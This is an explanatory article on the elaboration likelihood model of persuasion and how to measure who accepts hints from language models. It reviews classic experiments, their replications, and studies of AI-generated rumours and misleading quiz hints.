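# Who accepts hints from a language model: the elaboration likelihood model and how to measure susceptibility

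## The elaboration likelihood model and what counts as a hint

People who use a language model, a program that writes text in reply to a request, often read its suggestion while they are still making up their own minds. Suppose a quiz asks which planet has the shortest day, and a player leans towards Jupiter without being sure. An AI assistant then suggests Mercury, on the grounds that it is closest to the Sun and moves the fastest. This sounds plausible but is wrong. Mercury's speed around the Sun gives it the shortest year, but it turns on its axis very slowly, while Jupiter spins once in about ten hours. Some players will switch to Mercury and others will stay with Jupiter.

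The elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, offers an explanation of who does which. (The "model" in its name is a psychological model, not a language model.) The American psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed it in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Its main claim is that persuasion works differently depending on how much a person thinks about the content of a message. A player who stops to ask what speed around the Sun has to do with the length of a day will probably see the flaw. A player who is tired or doesn't much care about the quiz may take the answer because it came from an AI and sounded sure.

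The elaboration likelihood model began as an attempt to make sense of conflicting results. By the 1970s psychologists had run many persuasion experiments, and Petty and Cacioppo (1986), in *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, recount that nearly every variable increased persuasion in some of them, decreased it in others and had no effect in the rest. Even an expert source sometimes made a message less persuasive. Petty and Cacioppo had started with a narrower question, why some attitude changes last and others fade, and came to think that two different processes were at work. They later set out the theory as seven postulates. Teeny and Petty (2026), in *From advertisements to word of mouth*, apply it to advertising and consumers' recommendations, and *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (2026) lists it as one of the two most popular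 psychological approaches to how people respond to conversational agents.

### Elaboration and the two routes

Elaboration is how much a person thinks about the content of a message, weighing it against what they know. Petty and Cacioppo treat it as a continuum that runs from giving no thought to the reasons in the message to examining every one and working the results into existing beliefs. The central route, at the upper end, is persuasion through careful thought about the reasons given. The peripheral route, at the lower end, is persuasion with little thought about the reasons, through simple signals such as who is speaking. These signals are called cues, which are features of the message or its source that can persuade without any weighing of reasons. Length, fluency and an AI label can all work as cues, and cues have less influence as elaboration rises.

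Elaboration is narrower than mental effort because it includes only thinking about the subject itself. Petty and Cacioppo illustrate this with two students taking a multiple-choice exam. One has studied, relates each option to what they remember of the material, and picks the one that seems most likely to be true. The other does not know the material or does not care, and uses rules about exams in general, such as that "a" is seldom the right answer, or that "b" is a better guess when "c" has come up twice already. The second student may be thinking quite hard, but not about the subject of the question. The same is true of a quiz player who thinks about how clever AI has become but never considers the claim about Mercury.

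How far up the continuum a person goes depends on motivation, the willingness to think about the message, and ability, being in a position to do so. The central route requires both. Someone who badly wants to get the planet question right but knows no astronomy cannot check the assistant's reason. Petty and Cacioppo expect that person to fall back on cues, much as someone indifferent would.

Motivation and ability depend partly on the person. For motivation, the theory uses need for cognition, a person's lasting tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking, which researchers measure by questionnaire. In the 1950s psychologists used the same phrase for a need to find order and meaning in experience, which a person can satisfy by taking an expert's word. Cacioppo and Petty redefined it in 1982 as an inclination towards thinking itself. People who score high on it do somewhat better on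 tests of verbal intelligence, but it describes how much people like thinking rather than how well they do it. For ability, the main difference between people is prior knowledge, meaning what a person knows about the question before the hint, as shown by their performance rather than their own rating.

The situation also affects how much thought people give a message. They are more motivated to think when the outcome affects them, and less able to when they are distracted or short of time. Petty and Cacioppo cite the argument that nobody has the time or capacity to scrutinise every persuasive message they receive in a day, and that trying to might be irrational, so they do not treat shortcuts as a failing.

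Thinking more about a message can make it more or less persuasive, depending on how strong its arguments are. Petty and Briñol (2008), in *Psychological Processes Underlying Persuasion*, report that distraction makes strong arguments less persuasive, because it interrupts favourable thoughts, and weak arguments more persuasive, because it interrupts objections. The elaboration likelihood model's predictions about hints are based on this difference.

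### The senior-exam experiment

The classic test of the two routes comes from Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*. They told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the chancellor wanted recommendations for new policies, and that the psychology department was helping to rate recorded policy statements for broadcast quality. Each student heard one recording over headphones. In every recording, the same man argued that seniors should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating.

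The experiment varied three things, which made eight groups of about 18 students. Half the students read that the changes would come the following year, when the exam would affect them, and half that they would come in ten years. Half learned that the statement drew on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor, and half that it drew on a report by a class at a local high school. Half heard strong arguments and half heard weak ones. The strong arguments used statistics and other evidence, for instance that falling test scores had recovered at universities that brought in the exam. The weak arguments relied on opinion and anecdote, such as a story about a friend of the author's who had taken a similar exam and now held a prestigious academic post.

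Both versions contained eight arguments and were the same length. Petty and colleagues matched them in response to an experiment by Chaiken (1980), who had found that involved listeners responded to the number of arguments and uninvolved ones to how likable the speaker was. Their objection was that a listener can notice that there are many arguments without thinking about any of them, so the number is itself a cue. Chaiken's theory, the heuristic-systematic model, is the closest rival to Petty and Cacioppo's. It also separates careful ("systematic") processing from reliance on rules of thumb, but it puts more emphasis on both kinds of processing happening at once and adding to each other, while Petty and Cacioppo stress the trade-off between them.

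The table shows the average attitude towards the exam in each group on a standardised scale, where higher scores mean a more favourable attitude. Another 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18.

| Exam would start | Arguments | Expert source | Non-expert source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 |
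| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 |

Students with something at stake relied on the arguments, while the others relied mostly on the source. In a simple average of the cells, strong arguments beat weak ones by about 1.1 points when the exam was a year away, and the expert source added only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the gap between strong and weak arguments shrank to about 0.3 and the expert source's advantage grew to about 0.7.

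The statistical support is weaker than those averages suggest. The test of whether the source mattered more when the exam was distant only just reached significance (F(1, 137) = 3.92, p < .05). The corresponding test for argument strength gave a stronger result (F(1, 137) = 6.05, p < .02). Students in the ten-year condition may have given the arguments some weight. When the source was the high-school class, strong arguments still scored half a point higher than weak ones, though the difference was not significant with groups this small. This is roughly what we would expect if elaboration is a continuum and a distant exam reduces it without eliminating it.

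Two side results bear on hints. The first is that students judged the source partly by its arguments. They rated the expert source only slightly better qualified than the high-school class (6.8 against 5.7 on an 11-point scale), but rated a source with strong arguments much better qualified than one with weak arguments (7.6 against 4.9), so the experiment separated cues from reasons less cleanly than intended. The same could easily happen with a language model, since a good explanation makes an assistant look competent. The second result is that personal relevance made no difference to how many arguments students could recall, and recall had almost no correlation with agreement. Asking people what they remember of a hint would therefore be a poor way to measure how much they thought about it.

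### What the label "AI" can do

The same feature of a message can be a cue for one person and a reason for another. What counts as a reason depends on what the person cares about, and whether it persuades them as a reason depends on how much they think about it. Petty and Cacioppo give the example of a cigarette advertisement that shows riders in mountain scenery above a list of twenty reasons to buy the brand. An older smoker who worries about health may find real reasons in the list. A teenager who smokes for the image may find them in the scenery, and a teenager who does not smoke may be impressed by the length of the list.

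The label "AI" on a hint can also work in two ways. Under low elaboration it is a cue, so a player who believes that computers get facts right answers Mercury without thinking further. A more thoughtful player may use the label as a reason, asking how often such assistants are right about astronomy and considering that along with the claim about speed.

The label can also change how much people think. Petty and Briñol describe an experiment in which people read a message more carefully when they doubted the source's trustworthiness. By analogy, a player who distrusts AI might check the Mercury claim more closely than one who trusts it. This effect should be strongest in the middle of the continuum, among people who aren't already inclined to think a lot or a little about the claim.

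Readers can also be biased when elaboration is high. In another experiment that Petty and Briñol review, readers thought carefully about an ambiguous message on a topic that mattered to them, and the source's expertise biased their thoughts. When the topic was unimportant, expertise acted as a simple cue and did not affect their thoughts. A player who trusts the assistant might likewise think hard about Mercury and use that effort to find some sense in which the hint could be right.

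Petty and Briñol add that a source can also change how much confidence people have in the thoughts they have already had. Tormala, Briñol and Petty gave people a strong or a weak message about a new painkiller and only then revealed its source, either a federal agency or a 14-year-old's class report. The agency was more persuasive than the class report after the strong message but less persuasive after the weak one, because people trusted their own objections more when they thought the information was sound. A later experiment found this effect on confidence only when the source was revealed after the message. Moving the words "written by AI" from above a hint to below it could therefore change the result.

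A label's average effect on acceptance (giving the hinted answer after seeing the hint, for whatever reason) doesn't show which role the label is playing. In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala says that people in more recent studies were more open to opposing arguments from an AI because they believed that AI has no wish to persuade, no inherent bias and a wealth of information. These beliefs made them more willing to engage, which may mean they thought more about the arguments, but the same beliefs could also bias their thoughts in the AI's favour or replace thinking altogether.

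### Bare hints, reasoned hints and conversations

A hint is a short model-written message that points to an answer. A bare hint, such as "The answer is Mercury," gives no reasons. A reasoned hint gives at least one, such as the claim that Mercury moves fastest. The distinction matters because people elaborate on a message partly by evaluating its arguments, and a bare hint has none. Someone who reads a bare hint can still search their memory for facts about Mercury.

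Hint quality is how well a hint's reasons stand up to careful thought, so only a reasoned hint has it. A hint with the right answer can still be low in quality if its reason is poor, as in "Jupiter, because it is the largest planet." A reasoned hint is also longer than a bare one, and length is a cue, so accepting reasoned hints more often than bare ones does not show that people weighed the reasons. Petty and colleagues solved the same problem by fixing the number of arguments at eight.

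*Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations with language models, found that the models persuade mainly through logic, evidence and structured reasoning, while people rely more on emotion, the testimony of others and social pressure. The paper assigns the models' style to the central route and the human style to the peripheral one. But style alone doesn't determine the route on Petty and Cacioppo's account, because the route depends on how the reader processes the text. If an orderly paragraph of evidence persuades a reader who doesn't check the evidence, it does so by the peripheral route, and its orderliness may well be the cue.

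A conversation is a different treatment from a written hint. The person can object that speed around the Sun sets the length of the year, and the assistant can concede or offer a new argument. No two participants then read the same message, and the exchange takes longer than reading a hint. These differences might increase elaboration, and persuasion along with it. Argyle et al. (2025) tested this idea with political messages on immigration and school education. Every kind of AI persuasion they tried shifted attitudes compared with the control, but interaction with the AI was not much more persuasive than a single generic message. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, the published version, reports a little over 300 people in each of six conditions for each topic, so the study was far larger than the one in Missouri. The result is weaker evidence against the theory than it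 looks, because more elaboration should help a message only if the arguments are good, and chatting with the assistant may not have made people think much harder.

### From attitudes to answers

Petty and Cacioppo built their theory for attitudes, which they define as general evaluations of oneself, other people, objects and issues. They note that attitudes cannot be correct "in any absolute sense" and that people judge them by standards that vary with the person and the situation. A hint usually concerns a question that has a correct answer, unlike the question of whether seniors should sit a comprehensive exam.

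Much of the theory carries over. Its first postulate is that people want to hold correct attitudes, and quiz players presumably want correct answers at least as much. Petty and Cacioppo also used the two exam students, who answer questions with right answers, to illustrate the two routes. They expected the student who thinks about the material to be right more often, though this was not guaranteed. They offered this as an analogy and did not test it.

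The meaning of a strong argument changes when the question is factual. For the 1981 experiment, Petty and colleagues used a pretest to choose strong arguments, which drew mostly favourable thoughts, and weak ones, which drew mostly objections. That definition is workable for attitudes, but a reason can satisfy nearly everyone in the pretest and still lead to a false answer to a factual question. Careful thought protects people only from flaws they can find, so a false hint with a convincing reason might be most persuasive to the people who think about it most.

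In the theory, prior knowledge enables people to examine reasons, but with a factual question it may also supply the answer. A player who knows that Jupiter spins in ten hours can dismiss Mercury without thinking about orbital speed, whereas nothing a student knew in 1981 could have settled the exam question that way. Low acceptance among knowledgeable people is therefore weak evidence that they took the central route.

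Taking the peripheral route can also be reasonable. Suppose nine out of ten hints a player has seen from an assistant were right. If the player would otherwise be guessing, it is sensible to accept the next hint on that track record without examining it. Petty and Cacioppo would class this as peripheral, because the player has not examined the merits of the answer. The unimodel, a competing theory that *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* also describes, drops the two routes and treats arguments and cues as functionally equivalent inputs to a single process of inference. That seems a fair description of how a sensible person uses a track record on factual questions, and it is a reason to be careful about calling such a person gullible.

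A difference in motive may work in the other direction. Petty and Cacioppo contrast a couple choosing a mortgage, who do not mind which bank is best, with parents deciding whether their children are delinquents. They expect fairly objective thinking from the couple and biased thinking from the parents. Most quiz questions resemble the mortgage choice, because players have little stake in which answer is right. That could change once a player has typed in an answer, such as "Jupiter", and has it to defend.

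The theory's last postulate is the hardest to apply to hints. It holds that changes through the central route last longer, resist counterarguments better and predict behaviour better than changes through the peripheral route. But a quiz player usually answers once, seconds after reading the hint. A player who took Mercury on the assistant's word gives the same answer as one who found the argument about speed convincing, and telling them apart might require repeating the question a week later.

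## What the model predicts about who accepts a hint

Another way to tell such players apart is to give them many hints, some with good reasons and others with poor ones. A player who accepts the well-argued hints much more often is probably responding to the reasons, while one who accepts both kinds equally often is probably going by something else. The elaboration likelihood model's main prediction about hints is about the size of the gap between these two acceptance rates.

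### Need for cognition and hint quality

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo argue that when people examine a message fairly impartially, they see the merits of good arguments and the faults of bad ones more clearly. People high in need for cognition, who enjoy thinking, should therefore accept more of the hints with good reasons than other people do, and fewer of the hints with bad reasons. Whether they accept more or fewer hints overall depends on how many of the hints they get have good reasons.

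An example with invented numbers shows how this works. "Strong" hints come with good reasons and "weak" hints with poor ones. Each cell gives the share of hints that people accept.

| Need for cognition (invented data) | Strong hints | Weak hints | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 30% | 55% | 50 points |
| Low | 60% | 50% | 55% | 10 points |

Suppose two researchers both measure correctly, but one uses only weak hints and the other only strong ones. The first would find that high scorers' acceptance rate is 20 points lower than low scorers', and report that thoughtful people resist AI suggestions. The second would find that it is 20 points higher, and report that thoughtful people are susceptible to them.

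Most studies mix strong and weak hints. If a share *p* of the hints is strong, high scorers' acceptance rate minus low scorers' is 20*p* − 20(1 − *p*), or 40*p* − 20, percentage points. The difference is +10 points when three in four hints are strong and −10 points when one in four is. Anyone comparing experiments on need for cognition with language models therefore first needs to know how good the hints were.

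The averages are equal only because of the numbers chosen for this example. If low scorers found the assistant impressive, they might accept 80% of strong hints and 70% of weak ones, which would be more hints overall than high scorers accept. If they distrusted AI, the figures might be 40% and 30%. In both cases the gap between strong and weak hints is still 10 points. The theory predicts an interaction, meaning that the effect of one variable (hint quality) depends on another (need for cognition). In the table the interaction is 50 − 10 = 40 points, and cues can raise or lower the averages without changing it.

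The prediction does not cover bare hints, because they give no reasons that could be good or bad. It may also be weaker for short reasoned hints than for the page-long messages in most persuasion experiments. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) defends the unimodel. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, the unimodel treats the two routes as one process dealing with easy or hard information. A one-sentence hint is easy to read, and even someone who dislikes thinking can spare a few seconds for it. If its flaw is also easy to see, high and low scorers may reject it about equally often.

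### Two predictions about prior knowledge

Prior knowledge gives people the ability to find faults in a hint, so, much like need for cognition, it should widen the gap in acceptance between strong and weak hints.

The effects of knowledge and need for cognition should also depend on each other, since the central route requires both ability and motivation. A player who loves puzzles but knows no astronomy should respond to the planet question more like someone with a low need for cognition. The 50-point gap in the example should therefore appear mainly among high scorers who know enough to check the hint. A study that does not account for knowledge will average these players with high scorers who cannot check it, and will find a smaller interaction.

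Players who cannot check a reason may judge it by its appearance, such as its length. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, discuss how people could learn to treat length as a sign of strength if the strong messages they meet tend to be longer and more detailed. The players who know least should then be the most likely to accept a long hint with a poor reason.

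The model also predicts that knowledge biases thinking towards what a person already believes. Petty and Cacioppo point out that people often know more in support of one side of an issue, which makes them more likely to favour that side even when they are trying to be fair. O'Keefe, in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*, adds that people tend to have favourable thoughts about a message they already lean towards and unfavourable ones about a message they lean against. PsyPost's *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* reports on research into this bias that used political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States. Questions about planets arouse less feeling, so the bias may be milder in a quiz.

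Ability and bias often lead to the same behaviour. A player who correctly believes that Jupiter has the shortest day will reject the Mercury hint either way. They lead to different behaviour when a well-informed player is wrong. Suppose a player knows that Jupiter takes almost twelve years to orbit the Sun, concludes that it must also spin slowly, and answers Mercury. The assistant then correctly suggests Jupiter and gives a good reason, that it spins once in about ten hours. If knowledge mainly helps people judge reasons, this player should switch more readily than a novice. If it mainly biases them, the player should switch less readily, because they already have an objection. An experiment that gives only false hints to people who began with the right answer cannot show which prediction is correct. Even a better-designed experiment will have few useful cases, because knowledgeable people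 are rarely wrong.

### The 1983 experiment and its replications

Cacioppo, Petty and Morris ran the classic test of the need-for-cognition prediction in 1983. Students who had scored in the top or bottom third on the need for cognition questionnaire read either strong or weak arguments for a comprehensive exam at their university, the same kind of proposal as in the Missouri experiment. They rated the arguments and said how persuasive they found them. Strong arguments got much better ratings than weak ones, and the difference was larger among high scorers (F(1, 110) = 22.45, p < .001). The degrees of freedom imply about 114 students. Macmillan's *Need for Cognition*, a textbook summary, reports the same pattern in the students' attitudes towards the exam.

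*Many Labs 3* (Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment with 2,365 students. The project tested this effect and nine others at 20 sites, mainly to find out whether results change over a semester. Students again rated strong arguments better than weak ones, but the gap did not vary detectably with their need for cognition (F(1, 2361) = 0.129, p = .72).

To save time, Ebersole and colleagues measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the original study's 34, and the short questionnaire was less reliable (0.67 against 0.87, where 1 means no measurement error). They also included students with middling scores, who dilute a contrast between extremes. They argued that lower reliability would shrink a real effect but was unlikely to eliminate it in a sample this large. When they reanalysed only the top and bottom thirds of scorers, they still found no interaction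 (p = .29).

A more serious problem is that argument quality had much less effect than in 1983. Leaving other effects aside, it accounted for 59% of the variation in ratings in the original study and about 3% in the replication. If students barely noticed which arguments were weak, there was little effect for need for cognition to strengthen. Ebersole and colleagues checked whether sites with a larger difference between strong and weak arguments also had a larger interaction with need for cognition. If anything, they had a smaller one (r = −.39, p = .087), though a correlation across 20 sites is weak evidence.

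Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the project's methods could explain its result. Luttrell, Petty and Xu tested some of these suggestions the following year and found the interaction with a revised protocol but not with the Many Labs 3 one. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues then repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 participants (*Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, 2017). They found the interaction again with the revised protocol (p < .001), but the effect was much smaller than Luttrell and colleagues had estimated.

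The next table compares three of these studies. Partial eta squared is the share of the variation that an effect accounts for once the other effects are set aside. The last column, a rough conversion into standard deviations, shows how much wider the gap between strong and weak arguments was for high scorers than for low scorers.

| Study | Participants | Partial eta squared of the interaction (95% interval) | Extra gap for high scorers |
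|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioppo, Petty and Morris (1983) | about 114 | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.29) | 1.8 |
| Ebersole and colleagues (2016) | 2,365 | 0.00005 (0 to 0.002) | 0.03 |
| Ebersole and colleagues (2017), revised protocol | 1,219 over both protocols | 0.024 (0.006 to 0.053) | 0.6 |

None of the three intervals overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the differences. The methods or the students probably matter, but it isn't clear how. The 2017 replication did not confirm that the revised protocol works better than the Many Labs 3 one (p = .135). That doesn't show the two are equally good, and Ebersole and colleagues still recommend the revised protocol, with large samples, for future research.

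Wegener and Fabrigar (2018), in *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, complain that replications seldom test competing explanations of their own results, especially when a questionnaire or set of materials may no longer measure what it did in the original study. An argument that impressed students in 1983 might look odd to students thirty years later. The complaint is fair, but the nine-site study did test a competing explanation and did not confirm it. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists the Many Labs 3 outcome as "mixed". That seems generous, because the part that replicated was that good arguments persuaded people more than bad ones, which can be explained without the elaboration likelihood model.

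The wider literature gives the theory more support. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis, which pooled 134 effects, broadly confirmed the central prediction, according to Simply Psychology. But if small experiments were easier to publish when they found the interaction, the pooled result will be too favourable. The interaction between need for cognition and argument quality is probably real, but much smaller than the 1983 experiment suggested. Researchers studying hints should not expect to find anything close to the 40 points in the invented example.

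### Are strong arguments strong by definition?

The central prediction also faces a logical objection. Petty and Cacioppo's pretest classifies messages as strong or weak by the thoughts they produce in people told to think about them, so it seems to follow automatically that strong messages persuade careful readers better. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) quotes the 1990 passage in which O'Keefe made this objection and compared the finding to the discovery that "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." He added that no result could count against the theory. If strong arguments failed to persuade careful readers, researchers would conclude that the arguments hadn't been strong or that the readers hadn't been careful.

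The objection is right about careful readers but does not cover the whole prediction. The pretest shows how people respond when an experimenter tells them to think, but not who will think without being told or whether a questionnaire can identify those people. That part of the prediction can fail, as it did in Many Labs 3, where high and low scorers were equally sensitive to argument quality. O'Keefe's worry about excuses is harder to answer, because the dispute over Many Labs 3 was about just such questions of materials and measures. Luttrell, Petty and Xu did at least test their explanation in a way that could have proved it wrong.

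Another reply is that the strong arguments really are better. In *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two judges used a checklist from argumentation theory to examine 18 of Petty and Cacioppo's arguments for the comprehensive exam. One question was whether something else could explain a claimed benefit. About 25% of the answers counted against the weak arguments and 3% against the strong ones. O'Keefe himself has said that the strong messages make better arguments by independent standards. In his essay on dual-process models, he takes comfort from research showing that good arguments sometimes persuade people.

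Areni notes, in *The Effects of Structural and Grammatical Variables on Persuasion*, that researchers have mostly treated argument quality as a convenient tool and not asked what it consists of. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, had earlier divided it into how likely a proposal is to have the claimed consequence and how desirable that consequence would be. A strong argument for the exam promised graduates higher starting salaries, while a weak one mentioned that the exam would make students more anxious. When Areni and Lutz asked people to rate the arguments, the ratings of strong and weak ones differed only in desirability. The checklist turned up faults of both kinds, so the people who rated the arguments seem to have missed the faults in likelihood.

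Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken separately varied how desirable an argument's consequences were, how well the argument supported the claim that they would happen, and how much the issue affected the reader. Arguments with more desirable consequences were more persuasive, but better support made no difference. Readers' involvement made no difference either, although the elaboration likelihood model predicts that it should.

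This is a bigger problem for hints than the circularity. Whether Jupiter has the shortest day has no good or bad consequences for a quiz player, who only has to judge whether the reason makes that answer likely. Readers in these experiments tended to overlook this part of argument quality. The classic results may show mainly that careful readers notice unwelcome consequences, in which case we can infer little from them about hints. People may also look harder for factual errors when they know there is a right answer, but the experiments on exam policy cannot settle whether they do.

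### False hints with no visible fault

A careful reader can find the fault in the Mercury hint from its text, because speed around the Sun is irrelevant to the question. Suppose the assistant instead suggests Saturn, saying that it spins once in about nine hours while Jupiter takes about ten. This reason is relevant, and the answer would follow if the figures were correct. But Saturn takes more than ten and a half hours, and a reader can't tell that from the hint.

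The Saturn hint is probably a strong message in Petty and Cacioppo's terms. If it works like the strong hints in the invented example, high scorers will accept it 80% of the time and low scorers 60%, so the people who think more would be more susceptible.

Suppose that players know nothing about the answers and respond only to hint quality. Thinking then helps them tell true hints from false ones only if true hints are strong more often. Discrimination is how much more often a person accepts true hints than false ones. Here it equals the person's gap between strong and weak hints, multiplied by the difference between the share of true hints that are strong and the share of false hints that are. With the same gaps as before, if 90% of true hints and 30% of false ones are strong, high scorers discriminate by 50 × 0.6 = 30 points and low scorers by 10 × 0.6 = 6. If 90% of both are strong, neither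 group can tell true hints from false ones. If false hints are strong more often than true ones, high scorers do worse than low scorers.

With a hint like the one about Saturn, prior knowledge should matter more than need for cognition, because only someone who knows how fast Saturn spins can object to the figure. A thoughtful player might still hesitate over a number without a source, but the theory doesn't predict how many will. It predicts how people respond to strong and weak reasons, but not which false hints they will find strong.

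A researcher who judges the quality of a hint after seeing the answers can make either result fit the theory. If high scorers reject a false hint more often than low scorers do, the researcher can call the hint weak, and if they accept it more often, the researcher can call it strong. To test the prediction, the researcher has to settle the quality of each hint before seeing anyone's answers, preferably by having people outside the study judge the reasons it gives.

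### Guessing the route from what people write

A researcher could try to avoid all this by reading what people say about a message. Hou tried this in the 2025 paper *Analyzing the persuasion mechanism of AI-generated rumors via the elaboration likelihood model*, using 11,942 comments from Chinese video platforms and news sites. The comments were about AI-generated rumours, such as a fake report that the Hanging Monastery, an old cliffside temple, had collapsed. Two coders assigned each comment to the central route if it gave evidence, questioned the source or discussed wider issues, and to the peripheral route if it mainly expressed emotion, deferred to authority or the majority, attacked someone or simply agreed. They assigned 90.5% to the peripheral route. Hou concluded that realistic AI content leaves people less willing and less able to think.

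The comments don't support that conclusion. Many of the "peripheral" ones come from people whom the rumour had not persuaded, so they can't show persuasion by the peripheral route. Some commenters demanded punishment for whoever had spread the rumour, which suggests that they already knew it was false. An angry comment doesn't show whether they worked this out carefully or read it in a news report.

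In one of Hou's examples, a commenter wrote "Scared me to death, AI fakes are terrifying", and the coders called the comment peripheral. Another commenter wrote nearly the same words but first gave evidence, saying that they had been at the monastery that morning, and the coders called that comment central. The first commenter may have had an equally good reason for disbelieving the rumour without typing it. The coders agreed very well (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement), but this shows only that they applied the categories consistently.

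Hou acknowledges that comments do not measure thinking directly, and that the people who post them may be more emotional than those who only read. The study also had no comparison group. Angry one-line comments are common under most online videos, so we can't tell whether realism had any effect without comments on less realistic rumours or on rumours that people made without AI.

A study of hints could easily make the same mistake. A player who explains their answer with "the AI said so" may have checked the reason, found nothing wrong with it and given a short explanation, while one who repeats the assistant's point about Mercury's speed may have copied it without thinking about it. A better test would give the same answer to two similar groups of players, with a good reason for one group and a bad reason for the other, and count how many in each group accept it.

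## Counting when a hint has changed an answer

Some people who accept a hint would have given the same answer without it, so a count of acceptances overstates how many people the hint persuaded. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024), an early study of hints from a language model, shows how large this overstatement can be. The study used a quiz game, played 266 times at a public mathematics day and 48 times at a machine-learning conference.

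### The quiz game

Players faced 12 four-option questions in the style of *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?* and could ask for a hint at any stage. Llama-2-70B, a language model from 2023, had written the hints in advance, and players knew that some were misleading. A requested hint had a 62.5% chance of pointing to the right answer. Otherwise it pointed to one of the three wrong answers and gave a made-up justification. Players who answered without asking for a hint had a 50% chance of seeing the message "Are you sure about your answer?" and a hint for one of the other options. They could then answer again.

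Players followed 459 of the 1,373 false hints they saw, or 33.4%. Age, gender, education and event had no significant effect on whether they followed hints. Players who had seen a larger share of true hints from the assistant were significantly more likely to follow its next hint, even when it was false.

Wilczyński and colleagues' data are too limited to support their suggestion that we may all be similarly vulnerable. Most of the games were played at the mathematics day, which had hardly any players over 40. The researchers also didn't measure need for cognition or prior knowledge, the two traits that matter most in the elaboration likelihood model. They themselves recommend collecting more detailed psychological data.

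The track-record result is also hard to interpret. Requested hints were true 62.5% of the time, but unrequested ones only about 26.5% of the time. Someone who often asked for help, perhaps because they knew little, therefore saw a larger share of true hints than someone who mostly answered alone. That person might have followed more hints regardless of how many were true. The analysis included how often each player saw hints, which probably removes some of this problem but not all.

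### Why 33.4% is not a rate of influence

With four options, a player who has no idea of the answer, asks for a hint and then ignores it will pick the hinted wrong answer 25% of the time by luck. If everyone behaved like this, the study would have recorded players as following a quarter of the false hints.

That baseline doesn't apply to unrequested hints, because those players had already chosen a different option. If nobody changed their answer without a hint, the baseline would be zero. But the question "Are you sure?" may itself make some people switch. If it made 15% of players switch and they chose at random among the other three options, 5% would choose the hinted answer without being influenced by the hint. To measure the actual baseline, the researchers would have needed a group that saw the message without a hint.

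Unrequested hints always contradicted the player's first answer, so anyone who had answered correctly could only get a false hint. Many of the false hints therefore went to people who knew the answer.

Overall, 44.9% of hints were true, which implies that players had requested about half of all hints. That would make roughly 480 of the false hints requested and 890 unrequested. Wilczyński and colleagues report that players abandoned a correct first answer in about 17% of the cases where a hint followed it. If players abandoned wrong first answers at the same rate, they followed about 150 of the unrequested false hints. They would then have followed about 310 of the 480 requested ones, or nearly 65%. The actual rate for requested hints is probably lower, since players with wrong first answers were presumably less sure and switched more. Still, the 33.4% seems to be an average of two very different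 rates. It would have been higher if players had asked for help more often, even if they were no easier to persuade.

The 17% is the cleaner figure because we know these players' first answers, and every change replaced a right answer with a wrong one. On one question, at least two players changed their answer from "lungs" to "eyes" when asked which part of the body bronchial infections mainly attack. The figure needs no correction for guessing among four options, though some of these players may have guessed correctly the first time, and the "Are you sure?" message may have caused some of the changes.

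Following a requested hint was also sensible. A player with no idea of the answer had a 25% chance of being right by guessing and a 62.5% chance by following the hint. Even a player who leaned towards another answer could do better by following it. Suppose someone gives Jupiter a 50% chance of having the shortest day and divides the rest equally among Mercury and two other planets. The hint names Mercury. The chance of getting that hint was 62.5% if Mercury is right, but only 12.5% if Jupiter is, because a false hint could name any of the three wrong answers. Multiplying each figure by the probability the player gave that planet makes Mercury the better bet by 5 to 3. A player who can't judge the hint's reason should keep Jupiter only if they were more than 62.5% sure of it before seeing the hint.

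Wilczyński and colleagues acknowledge that following the hints was statistically advantageous, but say this did not affect their conclusions because players didn't know the percentages. However, players could expect a quiz assistant to beat a blind guess without knowing the exact percentages, and the misleading hints looked to them like the helpful ones.

### Asking for an answer first

The obvious improvement is to ask everyone for an answer before they see a hint. Researchers who study advice call this a judge-advisor system, in which the "judge" answers, gets advice, and answers again. It also helps to ask people how sure they are of each answer before they see the hint, which is their initial confidence. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements between people and an AI. Each extra point of confidence on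 a five-point scale cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 42%, which makes about a ninefold difference in odds between the bottom and top of the scale. Only 27 people took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but a difference anywhere near that large could make a group that was only surer of its answers look resistant to persuasion.

But asking for a first answer may change how people treat the hint. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people in Spain judge defendants from witness testimony, with an AI assessment that was wrong in the last of three cases. People who judged before seeing the wrong assessment were more accurate, but this mainly shows that the assessment did harm, since they hadn't seen it yet. An earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, which Agudo and colleagues review, is more relevant.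 Participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal, and those who committed to an answer before seeing a wrong AI suggestion followed it less often. *First Impressions* (2026) similarly reports that AI summaries of product reviews often led to no revision when people had already read other customers' reviews.

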